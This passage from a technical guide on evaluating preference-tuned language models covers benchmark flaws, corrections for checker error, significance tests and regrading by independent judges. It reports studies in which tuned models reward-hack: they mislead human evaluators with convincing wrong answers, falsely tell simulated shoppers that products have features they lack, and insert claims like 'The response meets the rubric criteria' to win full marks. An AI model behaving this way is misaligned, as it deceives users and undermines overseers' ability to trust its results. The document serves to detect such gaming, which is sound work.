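The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that were hard for a strong model, and flawed tests are probably more common among those. If the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the whole benchmark would be flawed.

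Strict tests lower scores, and they can also favor memorization, because a model that has memorized the original repair can pass a test that a correct but different repair would fail. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems it had identified as almost impossible, and that in one case the model's reasoning included a memorized parameter that the tests required but the description did not mention. If the tuning data contain such repairs, the tuned model's score on these problems will rise even if the model has not become better at programming.

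OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and experienced engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Besides overly strict tests and incomplete descriptions, the reviewers found misleading descriptions and tests that covered so little that an unfinished repair could pass.

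Models can pass some of the broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of that score must come from broken tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit that judged 15–24% of the cases unsolvable. Unsolvable is a narrower category than broken, so this lower figure doesn't contradict OpenAI's 30%.

An evaluator with a few hundred tasks can run a similar small audit on the development set. The audit should include passes as well as failures, because checking only failures will find tests that are too strict but miss those that are too lenient.

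### Correcting for a known error rate

If the evaluator knows how often a check errs, simple algebra can remove the average effect. The true-accept rate is the share of correct answers that the check accepts, and the false-accept rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The observed pass rate mixes the two:

observed = true rate × true-accept rate + (1 − true rate) × false-accept rate

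Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed − false-accept rate) / (true-accept rate − false-accept rate)

If the check accepts 5% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones, an observed acceptance rate of 52% becomes (0.52 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 55.3%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). The formula has the same form as the earlier correction for a biased judge and works only if the check accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

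With these rates, the observed figure is too high when fewer than a third of the answers are correct and too low when more are. If the rates are the same for two models, the observed difference between them is always smaller than the true one, so a true gain of 10 points appears as 8.5.

The error rates themselves come from answers that people have marked by hand, and this adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give a standard error that includes it:

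SE = √( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² t(1 − t)/m₁ ) / (t − f)

Here p is the observed rate on n test answers, θ is the corrected rate, t and f are the true-accept and false-accept rates, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers marked by hand. With 500 independent test answers and 100 hand-marked answers of each kind, the corrected rate in the example has a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 2.2 for the uncorrected rate. The 3.3-point correction is smaller than the corrected rate's standard error, so reporting 55.3% without an interval overstates its precision.

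### When tuning changes the answer format

The correction assumes that the check errs equally often on both models. Preference tuning can easily break this assumption because it tends to change how a model formats its answers. Suppose both models answer 300 of 500 questions correctly. The starting model ends with "Answer: 408", while the tuned model puts the number in bold in the middle of a sentence, where the extraction program often misses it. The figures below are invented.

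| | Starting model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 300 | 300 |
| Correct answers accepted | 270 (90%) | 225 (75%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 (5%) | 10 (5%) |
| Observed rate | 56% | 47% |
| Corrected with the starting model's error rates | 60% | 49.4% |
| Correct answers among those rejected | 30 of 220 (14%) | 75 of 265 (28%) |

The tuned model appears nine points worse than the starting model, although the two are equally accurate. Applying the same correction to both models widens this false gap to 10.6 points. Correcting the tuned model's rate using its own true-accept rate of 75% would give the correct value of 60%.

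Extraction errors of this size are plausible. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to finish with "Final answer:" and scored them with standard extraction and matching rules. They compared these scores with labels from a language model that agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points lower each model's accuracy was under the rules than under the labels.

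| Model | Multiple choice | Answers from a passage | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 23.3 | 21.0 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.1 | 18.4 | 30.4 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 3.2 | 20.2 | 12.0 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 23.8 | 25.1 | 10.3 |

Two models from the same family can lose very different amounts on the same kind of question, and the causes also differ. Llama-3 70B lost 30.4 points in mathematics, 29.0 of them because the rules could not extract an answer. Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points on multiple choice, 23.3 of them because the extracted text didn't match the key. Counting only the responses without an extractable answer would have missed almost all of Qwen-3 32B's loss.

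These errors can change which model comes first. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), Gemma-3-27B ranked above Qwen-3-32B on MMLU when rules extracted the answers, but below it when people marked them. Newer models are affected too. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest on linguistics puzzles, reports that better extraction raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1, while runs that already followed the format did not change. Number formats also matter, since French and German use different decimal and thousands separators from English, and *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a standard extractor that ignores this.

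The effect isn't always important. When *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) repaired the extraction on a Korean dataset, the ranking of models hardly changed (it had a correlation of 0.99 with the old one). But errors of several points can leave a ranking unchanged if the models are far apart, whereas a tuned model and its starting model may differ by only two or three points. All these studies compare different models, so they don't show how much preference tuning alone changes the error rate. The evaluator has to measure that for the two models being compared.

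*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a shared correction can make a comparison less accurate when the error rates differ between models. The checkers were language models that marked answers right or wrong. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. By one checker's raw marks, Gemma was 12.7 points behind, and after the shared correction it was 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The gap between the checker's true-accept and false-accept rates was only 9 points on Gemma's answers, compared with 38 on Qwen's, and dividing by a small gap magnifies any mismatch.

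Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake but left an interval from about −64 to +53 points. A method called PPI++ did better, getting the direction right but overstating Gemma's lead at about 15 points. It starts from each model's accuracy on its hand-marked answers and adjusts this by part of the difference between the check's pass rate on all the model's answers and on the hand-marked ones. When a check is this poor, it is sensible to find a better one.

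Checking rejected answers by hand is the quickest way to discover the problem. The evaluator draws perhaps 100 rejected answers from each model, removes the models' names, shuffles the answers and has someone mark them against the answer key. In the invented example, about 14 of the starting model's rejected answers and 28 of the tuned model's would be correct. The difference is about 2.5 standard errors, enough to show that the correctness check treats the models unequally. Samples of 50 would often be too small to show this.

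The same samples can be used to roughly correct the totals. If 28% of the tuned model's 265 rejected answers are correct, about 74 should be added to the 235 accepted ones. The number of wrong answers to subtract, about ten here, can be estimated from a smaller sample of accepted answers. The corrected total is 299 correct answers out of 500. The same calculation gives 301 for the starting model, which eliminates the nine-point gap.

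If the extraction program is faulty, it is better to fix it and rerun it on the saved responses of both models, ideally on the development set before anyone opens the final test. If the fault appears only in the final test, the evaluator should report the scores before and after the repair and explain the change. Where the prompt required a particular format, failure to follow it is a real fault in the response, and the evaluator can report it as a separate rate for each model instead of counting those answers as wrong.

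## Reading preference and correctness together

For every held-out prompt with a checkable answer, the evaluator now knows which response the judge preferred and whether each response was right. Both results need to come from the same pair of responses. If the judge compares complaint letters while the correctness check covers arithmetic, the evaluator can report a win rate and an accuracy, but can't find out how often the judge preferred a wrong answer to a right one.

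The evaluator should report the preference and correctness results side by side rather than average them. Averaging would cause the same problem as counting correctness toward a rubric total, because a model that has learned to sound right without being right more often would still get a higher score.

### Wen and colleagues' experiment

The best-known evidence for this failure is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues tuned two seven-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning and asked people to judge answers from before and after tuning.

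One task was QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. The other was APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

For each task, people judged both models' answers to 250 questions without knowing which model had written them. They had three minutes to judge a QuALITY answer, with the passage available, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct decisions. Wen and colleagues counted an answer as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident that it was right, so approval here means that the evaluator believed the answer was correct, not that they liked its style.

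The table gives the results in per cent, before and after tuning. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| QuALITY, reward model trained for the task | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
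| APPS, two simplest unit tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the increases there. Wen and colleagues chose 200 of the 250 questions in equal numbers from those both models got right and those both got wrong, and the other 50 from those only one model got right, then reweighted the results. The last column therefore rests on about 100 questions per setting. This gives each increase a standard error of roughly seven points, so increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

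The programming reward shows how a program can win approval without being correct. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues imitated this by rewarding a program if it passed the two simplest tests in APPS, defined as those the starting model's programs passed most often. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.49 for the full test suite and 0.63 between two evaluators. The reward thus approximated a hurried reviewer's judgment well, but a program could earn all of it by handling ordinary inputs, even if it failed on difficult ones.

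After tuning, some wrong programs passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. For one problem, the tuned model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full test suite. The starting model's program failed the evaluator's first test, even though it passed 58.3% of the suite. The tuned model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made them harder to check by reading.

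Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward and repeated the human study on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had under the original rewards. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

### Faults in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the result may be due to bugs. While trying to build on the experiment, they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The cause seemed to be in the training code for QuALITY. The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but never the passage. The model being trained received at most the first few hundred tokens of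 the passage. They had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it rated 86–88% of them as lacking the information needed to answer. When the model can't find the answer and the reward model can't check it, training can improve little except how convincing the model sounds.

They then corrected one of the three settings, QuALITY with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 because it can read longer texts, and had the tuned model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passages account for most of the gain. Even with short passages, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern also depended on the older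 model or its prompts.

Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check long texts in limited time. That is a fair reason for the reward model not to see the passage, but a poor one for hiding most of it from the answering model, which a developer would normally try to avoid. Chandna and colleagues add that the original paper mentions neither choice.

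The critique is also limited because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. The APPS setup also cut off long problem descriptions, but this affected only about 30–35% of them, and the reward came from running real tests. The criticism therefore applies less to the programming result, though the experiment still has not been rerun with complete prompts.

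People accepted more wrong answers from these particular tuned models, and the critique doesn't change that. But the experiment no longer supports the claim that a standard RLHF pipeline would have the same effect, or one as large. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3*, a paper on models that process images and text, still cites it as having "demonstrated that RLHF can train models" to be more convincing without being more accurate. The word "can" makes this claim defensible, as long as readers don't take it as an estimate of how often this happens.

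### Satisfaction before the outcome is known

A newer experiment avoids one of these faults by giving the model in training all the facts. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop in which a chatbot could see every product's features, while the customer, played by a language model, had to ask about them. The customer gave feedback straight after the conversation. During training, the customer's satisfaction rose while the true value of its purchases fell. In one example, the tuned chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, though neither did.

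Liang and colleagues also trained a chatbot on feedback that the simulated customer gave after learning more about the outcome. They then had 200 people use one chatbot or the other. Utility in the table is −1 for a product that lacks the required feature, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
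|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An evaluator with only the ratings from right after the conversation would have called the chatbots equally good. The difference in utility is large. However, the study used just ten shopping scenarios with pre-generated replies, so its 200 participants provide less evidence about the chatbots than it might seem. The study also left out the chatbot from before training, so it can't show that tuning made matters worse for real customers, and the evidence that tuning did so comes only from the simulation.

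There is also theoretical support. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies a bias in human labels that predicts when a learned reward will favour agreeing with the user over being correct. Taken together, this work makes a good case that training against a judge who can't check the answers can raise approval without raising accuracy. It doesn't establish how common or large the effect is in ordinary preference tuning, so developers have to measure it for each tuned model.

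### The four-cell table

The models that always answered A or always B also show why accuracy totals aren't enough. The starting model that Wen and colleagues released chose B in 88.5% of cases. A tuned model that always answers B will disagree with it on about one question in ten, while one that always answers A will disagree with it on almost nine in ten. On a test with two options and a balanced key, all three models score about 50%.

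To see such differences, the evaluator groups the prompts by which of the two answers is right and counts the judge's preferences in each group. The invented example below has 400 independent prompts, no ties in the judge's preferences, and negligible errors in the correctness check.

| Correct answers | Prompts | Tuned model preferred | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 180 | 117 | 65% |
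| Starting model only | 32 | 16 | 50% |
| Tuned model only | 28 | 21 | 75% |
| Neither model | 160 | 112 | 70% |
| Total | 400 | 266 | 66.5% |

The starting model is right on 212 prompts (53%) and the tuned model on 208 (52%). This judge prefers the tuned model, whose win rate of 66.5% is well above 50%. The four groups show which prompts account for that preference.

When both answers are correct, the tuned model wins 65% of comparisons, and a difference in correctness can't be the reason. Its answers may be clearer or more useful, or the judge may just favor their length or format.

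Prompts that neither model answered correctly supply 112 of the 266 wins, or 42%. Preferring one wrong answer to another can be reasonable, since one may be closer to the truth or more open about its uncertainty. But the preference is a warning sign if the tuned model's errors have become harder to spot, which Wen and colleagues measured on questions that both models got wrong. The evaluator can't distinguish these two cases from the counts alone and should read a sample of the responses.

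On the 32 prompts where only the starting model is right, the judge prefers the tuned model's wrong answer 16 times. Each of these preferences raises the tuned model's win rate even though the user gets a worse answer.

When only the tuned model is correct, the judge prefers its answer on 21 of 28 prompts. These are the wins a developer would most want, and they make up only 8% of the total.

Where exactly one answer is right, the judge picks it in 16 + 21 = 37 of 60 cases, or 62%. The 95% interval runs from about 49% to 74%, so the judge may be little better than a coin toss. A slightly better baseline is a judge who ignores correctness and prefers the tuned model 67% of the time, as this judge does in the other two groups. Such a judge would pick the right answer in about 29 of the 60 cases. The actual 37 is about two standard errors higher, so correctness probably influences the judge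 a little.

The headline figures would not have shown this. Suppose the tuned model had won 120, 2, 27 and 117 comparisons in the four groups, in table order. The win rate would still be 66.5% and correctness would still go from 53% to 52%, but the judge would have picked the right answer in 57 of the 60 cases where only one answer was right. The developer could trust that judge's verdicts much more.

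### Testing the change in correctness

The evaluator also needs to know whether the fall from 53% to 52% could be due to chance. Both models answered the same prompts, so the two percentages aren't independent. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends McNemar's test (1947). The test ignores prompts that both models got right or both got wrong, because these can't show which model is more accurate. If the models are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be the one that got any remaining prompt right.

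In the example, 32 of the 60 disagreements favour the starting model and 28 favour the tuned model. Sixty flips of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 70% of the time, so the exact two-sided p-value is 0.70. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test because they only want to detect losses, which would give a p-value of about 0.35 here. The evaluator should choose between the two tests before seeing the results.

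An interval is more informative than a p-value. If b is the number of prompts that only the starting model gets right, c the number that only the tuned model gets right and n the total, the standard error of the change is

SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

With b = 32, c = 28 and n = 400, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points, so the change of −1.0 point has a 95% interval from about −4.8 to +2.8. Treating the two percentages as independent would give a standard error of 3.5 points and make the interval almost twice as wide.

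How often two models disagree doesn't show which one is more accurate. Kübler and colleagues tested compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 items. One version disagreed with the original on 8.7% of items and was no less accurate. Another disagreed on 9.0% and was 0.79 points less accurate, a loss far too large to be due to chance on that many items.

Some disagreement would occur without any tuning. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with randomness switched off, its results still differed on 1.3% of items because of rounding errors in the hardware. With a modest amount of randomness, about 20% of results on one large test changed from run to run. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports similar variation in a current model, Claude Opus 5. The model rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one run and 8 in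 another, but it gave the same verdict in both runs on only 11 of the 18.

Two runs of the starting model could produce a table much like this one, so the table doesn't show that tuning taught the model to answer 28 prompts and made it forget 32. The evaluator can check this by running the starting model twice and counting the prompts it answers correctly in only one of the runs.

A total can also hide a loss in one subject. Another compressed version of Llama dropped 0.11 points over all six benchmarks (p = 0.21). When Kübler and colleagues tested its largest drop on any single benchmark, adjusting for having picked the largest of six, the p-value was 0.014. A developer who has tuned a model mainly on chat may want to run the same kind of test on mathematics, programming and factual questions separately.

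Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping items on which the models are unlikely to disagree, since these add cost but hardly help detect a loss. They removed almost half of one benchmark this way and kept 86–89% of the disagreements. This saves money when correctness is the only question, but it would be a bad idea here because it would remove many of the prompts in the "both right" and "neither right" rows, where most of the tuned model's wins occur.

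### Why comparing only correct answers is misleading

Discarding wrong answers is an unreliable way to measure style alone, because tuning affects which answers are right and therefore which ones remain in the comparison.

Suppose that before tuning, a model answers 100 easy prompts and 100 hard ones correctly, with an average rubric score of 0.9 on the easy prompts and 0.6 on the hard ones. The average score of its correct answers is 0.75. If tuning leaves the easy answers unchanged but makes the model fail every hard prompt, that average rises to 0.9, even though no answer has improved.

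Using only prompts that both models answer correctly removes this error, because both averages then cover the same prompts. But tuning still partly determines which prompts those are, a mistake statisticians call conditioning on a post-treatment variable. The 65% win rate in the first row of the example describes 180 prompts that the tuned model still answers correctly. Its new style may suit those prompts but cause it to fail on others. The developer also can't compare the 65% with the same figure for a second tuned model, which will be right on a different set of prompts.

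Sorting prompts by the starting model's own results has a related flaw. If that model's answers vary from run to run, running it again would show apparent forgetting on the prompts it first got right and apparent learning on those it first got wrong. The tuned model gets 180 of the 212 prompts in the first group right (85%) and 28 of the 188 in the second (15%), and run-to-run variation could contribute to both changes.

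The rows of the four-cell table still help describe where the wins come from. But to measure the effect of tuning, the evaluator should use all the prompts, or group them by something fixed before tuning, such as a difficulty rating or whether an unrelated model can answer them.

### Setting a margin before claiming no loss

Correctness may have fallen despite the p-value of 0.70. The interval includes a loss of nearly five points, which would matter to most users. With 60 disagreements, the two-sided test detects a loss only if at least 39 of them favour the starting model, an observed drop of 4.5 points. The test may therefore have been too small to detect a real drop.

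Some researchers now report the sensitivity of their tests alongside negative results. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026), which compares two memory systems for chatbots, gives the smallest lead its test could detect, assuming 25% disagreement between the systems. That lead was 2.2 points with 1,985 questions, 5.5 points with 322 and 9.4 points with 108. These figures are 1.96 standard errors, so a true lead of that size would reach significance only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the leads would have to be about 3.1, 7.8 and 13.5 points.

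A claim that tuning did not reduce correctness needs a different test. Before opening the final test set, the evaluator writes down a margin, the largest acceptable drop in correctness. The tuned model passes if the data rule out a larger drop. For a one-sided 5% test, the observed change in correctness minus 1.645 standard errors must be above the negative of the margin.

In the example, that lower limit is −1.0 − 1.645 × 1.9, or about −4.1 points. The tuned model fails with a 2-point margin but would pass with a 5-point margin, so someone who chose the margin after seeing the result could get either verdict. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* is a good example of how to avoid this, because its planned comparisons were written down before the main test began.

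The number of prompts needed depends on the margin and on how often exactly one model is right. Kübler and colleagues give a formula for the chance of detecting a drop of a given size. Rearranging it gives the number of prompts needed, and the same arithmetic works for ruling out a drop of that size when the models are in fact equally accurate. For a one-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of passing,

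n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × disagreement / margin²

With 15% disagreement and a 2-point margin, n is 6.18 × 0.15 / 0.02², or about 2,300 prompts. The table gives rounded figures for other cases.

| Disagreement | 1-point margin | 2-point margin | 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,100 | 770 | 340 |
| 15% | 9,300 | 2,300 | 1,000 |
| 25% | 15,500 | 3,900 | 1,700 |

These sample sizes count independent prompts, so a set with several paraphrases per family needs more prompts, in proportion to its design effect. They also assume that tuning doesn't change the model's true accuracy. If the tuned model is one point less accurate, a test with 2,300 prompts and a 2-point margin will pass it only about a third of the time, and an 80% chance of passing would require about 9,300 prompts.

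The right margin depends on how much harm errors do and how many the starting model already makes. A two-point drop in accuracy adds one wrong answer in every 50. That increases errors by about 4% for a model that starts out right 53% of the time, but by 40% for one that starts out right 95% of the time, so a developer of a highly accurate model will usually want a tighter margin.

Few developers have 2,300 independent prompts with checkable answers, but those with fewer can still report how large a drop in correctness their data rule out. In the example, they could report that correctness fell by one point and that the test rules out a drop of more than about 4.2 points. This result would not show that tuning left correctness unchanged.

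With enough prompts, a drop can be statistically significant and still be within the margin. Kübler and colleagues tested a compressed 70-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 items and found a loss of 0.29 points, with a one-sided p-value of 0.025. The loss is probably real, but the data rule out one much larger than half a point, so the model would easily pass with a 2-point margin.

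## Testing whether the gain belongs to the judge or the rubric

A correctness check covers only the prompts that have checkable answers. On the rest, the evidence for a gain is a judge's score, often from the same judge that supplied the reward, as in the Thinking Machines tutorial, which reports a 98% win rate. To see how much of the gain comes from the model, the evaluator rescores the same saved responses with a different judge and rubric.

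It is best to change the judge and the rubric one at a time. The evaluator first has reference judges from other model families regrade the responses under the same rubric, so that any difference in the gain comes from the judge. The evaluator then removes the rubric or replaces it with criteria that training never rewarded. If the developer saved checkpoints, the evaluator also plots the training judge's and a reference judge's scores over the whole run to see when they began to diverge.

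### Regrading the same responses

Suppose three judges mark the same responses under the same rubric, with these invented scores out of 100:

| Judge | Starting model | Tuned model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge | 52 | 74 | +22 |
| Reference judge A | 41 | 49 | +8 |
| Reference judge B | 46 | 53 | +7 |

The reference judges are stricter with both models, so the evaluator assesses tuning by comparing gains rather than raw scores. About a third of the 22-point gain under the training judge also appears under the reference judges, and the other 14 or 15 points depend on the training judge. To get a standard error for this difference, the evaluator subtracts each prompt's gain under a reference judge from its gain under the training judge, and uses the results as d in the earlier formula for prompt families.

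The reference judges should come from other families because related models tend to make the same mistakes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares a judge from the training judge's own family with one from another family, using physician-written criteria. Before training, the related judge passed answers that the other judge failed on about a quarter of the criteria. After training, that share rose to nearly half, so a related judge would have understated the damage.

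Sometimes a stricter instruction to the same judge is enough to expose a false gain. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on science questions with two recipes. In one, the model first imitated a stronger model's finished answers. In the other, it first wrote its own drafts and learned from the stronger model's word-by-word probabilities on them. Both recipes then used reinforcement learning on rubric scores. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the model that had imitated finished answers described a derivation without giving it, added "The response meets the rubric criteria", and received full marks. The other model wrote out formulas and received 0.648.

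After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2% of the first model's responses and 1.7% of the second's. Wang, Shi and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged responses and told it not to credit mere claims of compliance. The first model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, so the second model's lead grew from six points to almost 49. For their main results, they had a different judge quote the supporting text for each criterion that concerned content, and they checked that the quotation was in the response. An evaluator can use this method too, and should apply it to every response from both models, since a keyword search will miss some empty claims.

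### How much of the new credit is undeserved

The most detailed regrading experiment is by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what it is supposed to measure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific prompts, each with its own rubric. In each subject, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. The reference judges were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, a panel that had no part in training.

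On the starting model's responses, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They call the undeserved share of this new credit the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that every reference judge rejects) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

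This invented example uses a rubric for complaint letters:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, previous checkpoint | Training judge, now | Reference judges who accept it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a specific remedy | 5 | no | yes | 3 of 3 |
| Gives a date for a reply | 3 | no | yes | 0 of 3 |
| Quotes the order number | 2 | no | yes | 1 of 3 |
| Names the product | 4 | yes | yes | 0 of 3 |

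The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 10. The reply date, with a weight of 3, is the only one that all three reference judges reject, so the rate is 3/10, or 30%. The order number doesn't count as undeserved because one reference judge accepts it. The product name is left out of the calculation because its credit isn't new, even though the training judge is apparently wrong about it.

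| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

With the weak judge in medicine, the rate also rose by about 25 points for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, so the problem isn't confined to small models.

The level of this rate is hard to interpret because a criterion can also become newly credited by chance. For example, if a model has stopped changing and fails 70% of its criteria, and a judge errs on 10% of verdicts, independently each time (invented figures), then 70% of the newly credited criteria are undeserved, compared with 21% of all credited criteria. The rate can therefore rise simply because real improvement has slowed and chance accounts for more of the newly credited criteria. Scoring two sets of responses from the same checkpoint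 gives a baseline for this effect. Chance alone would not explain the weak judge's results, however, because its scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off.

Training with the weak judge still produced some real gain. The panel's score for the medical model rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 and ended at 0.36. The pattern was similar on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physicians' rubrics, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and kept nearly all of its gain.

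### Three kinds of judging error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of undeserved credit from the four runs and had language models describe and sort them. The cases were of three kinds, in roughly equal numbers.

- Partial credit for compound criteria (36.0%). The criterion requires several things and the judge is satisfied with some of them. A letter that asks for a refund but sets no deadline might pass "asks for a refund and sets a deadline".
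- Implied content (34.6%). The response never makes the required point, and the judge infers it from context. A letter that sounds urgent might pass "gives a date for a reply".
- Loose matching (29.4%). The judge accepts a related idea, or just the right topic. A letter that mentions the seller's terms might pass "states the compensation due under the terms".

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind hardly differed between judges, subjects or stages of training. A better judge therefore makes fewer errors but doesn't eliminate any one kind. Rubric writers can prevent much of the partial-credit error by splitting compound criteria, and asking the judge to quote the response makes it harder for the judge to credit something that isn't stated there.

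How often the judge makes these errors on the starting model's responses is a poor guide to how often it will make them later. On the medical prompts, the weak judge wrongly credited only 10.3% of criteria before training began, so a developer who validated it only on those responses could reasonably have called it adequate.

### Judging without the rubric

Regrading under the same rubric can't detect a fault in the rubric. To check for one, Mahmoud and colleagues showed the panel the starting and tuned models' responses without the rubric. The judges saw each pair in both orders. They rated five qualities from 1 to 7, then gave an overall score.

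In medicine, with the strong training judge, the panel preferred the tuned model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it did not. The table shows how the average ratings without the rubric changed after tuning, on the experiment's own medical prompts and on HealthBench.

| Quality | Own prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
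| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench. Excluding ties, judges with the rubric preferred the tuned model on 68% of prompts, and judges without it preferred the starting model on 57%. Training with the strong judge instead of the weak one cut the fall in overall quality by more than half in medicine and by about four-fifths in science, though the starting model still came out ahead in all four runs.

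The instructions for the judges without the rubric were not neutral, because they said to score a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness also counts errors, so one or two wrong claims lower the score to 5 and three or four lower it to 3. A response that doubles in length with the same proportion of wrong claims will therefore lose marks. In a separate analysis of individual claims, responses that met more of the criteria for including something tended to contain more wrong claims, but not a higher proportion of them. Users may well prefer the shorter answers, but the 78.4% partly reflects these instructions. An evaluator would do well to add a second, plainer prompt, such as asking which response would serve the user better, and to settle the wording of both prompts before seeing any results.

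The choice of judge can matter even more. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the percentage of the time that each of two judges, given no rubric, preferred the untrained model to one trained on rubric scores.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7 | 93.6 |
| Science | 1.2 | 90.3 |
| Dialogue | 24.3 | 44.9 |
| Writing | 0.0 | 1.4 |

Both judges rated the tuned model worse in medicine and clearly better in writing. In science their ratings contradicted each other almost completely, so an evaluator using only one judge could have reported a large gain or a large loss, depending on which one they used. Judging without a rubric requires at least two judges from different model families, and when they disagree this much, people have to read the responses.

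### Criteria withheld from training

Another way to test the rubric is to score the responses on criteria that training never rewarded. These can be specific, so the result depends less on a judge's general taste. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* withheld HealthBench's physician-consensus criteria, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. Tuning raised the model's score from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of criteria it had trained on, but lowered it from 54.1 to 26.0 on the withheld criteria. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the tuned model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including one that the referral should not be buried in text.

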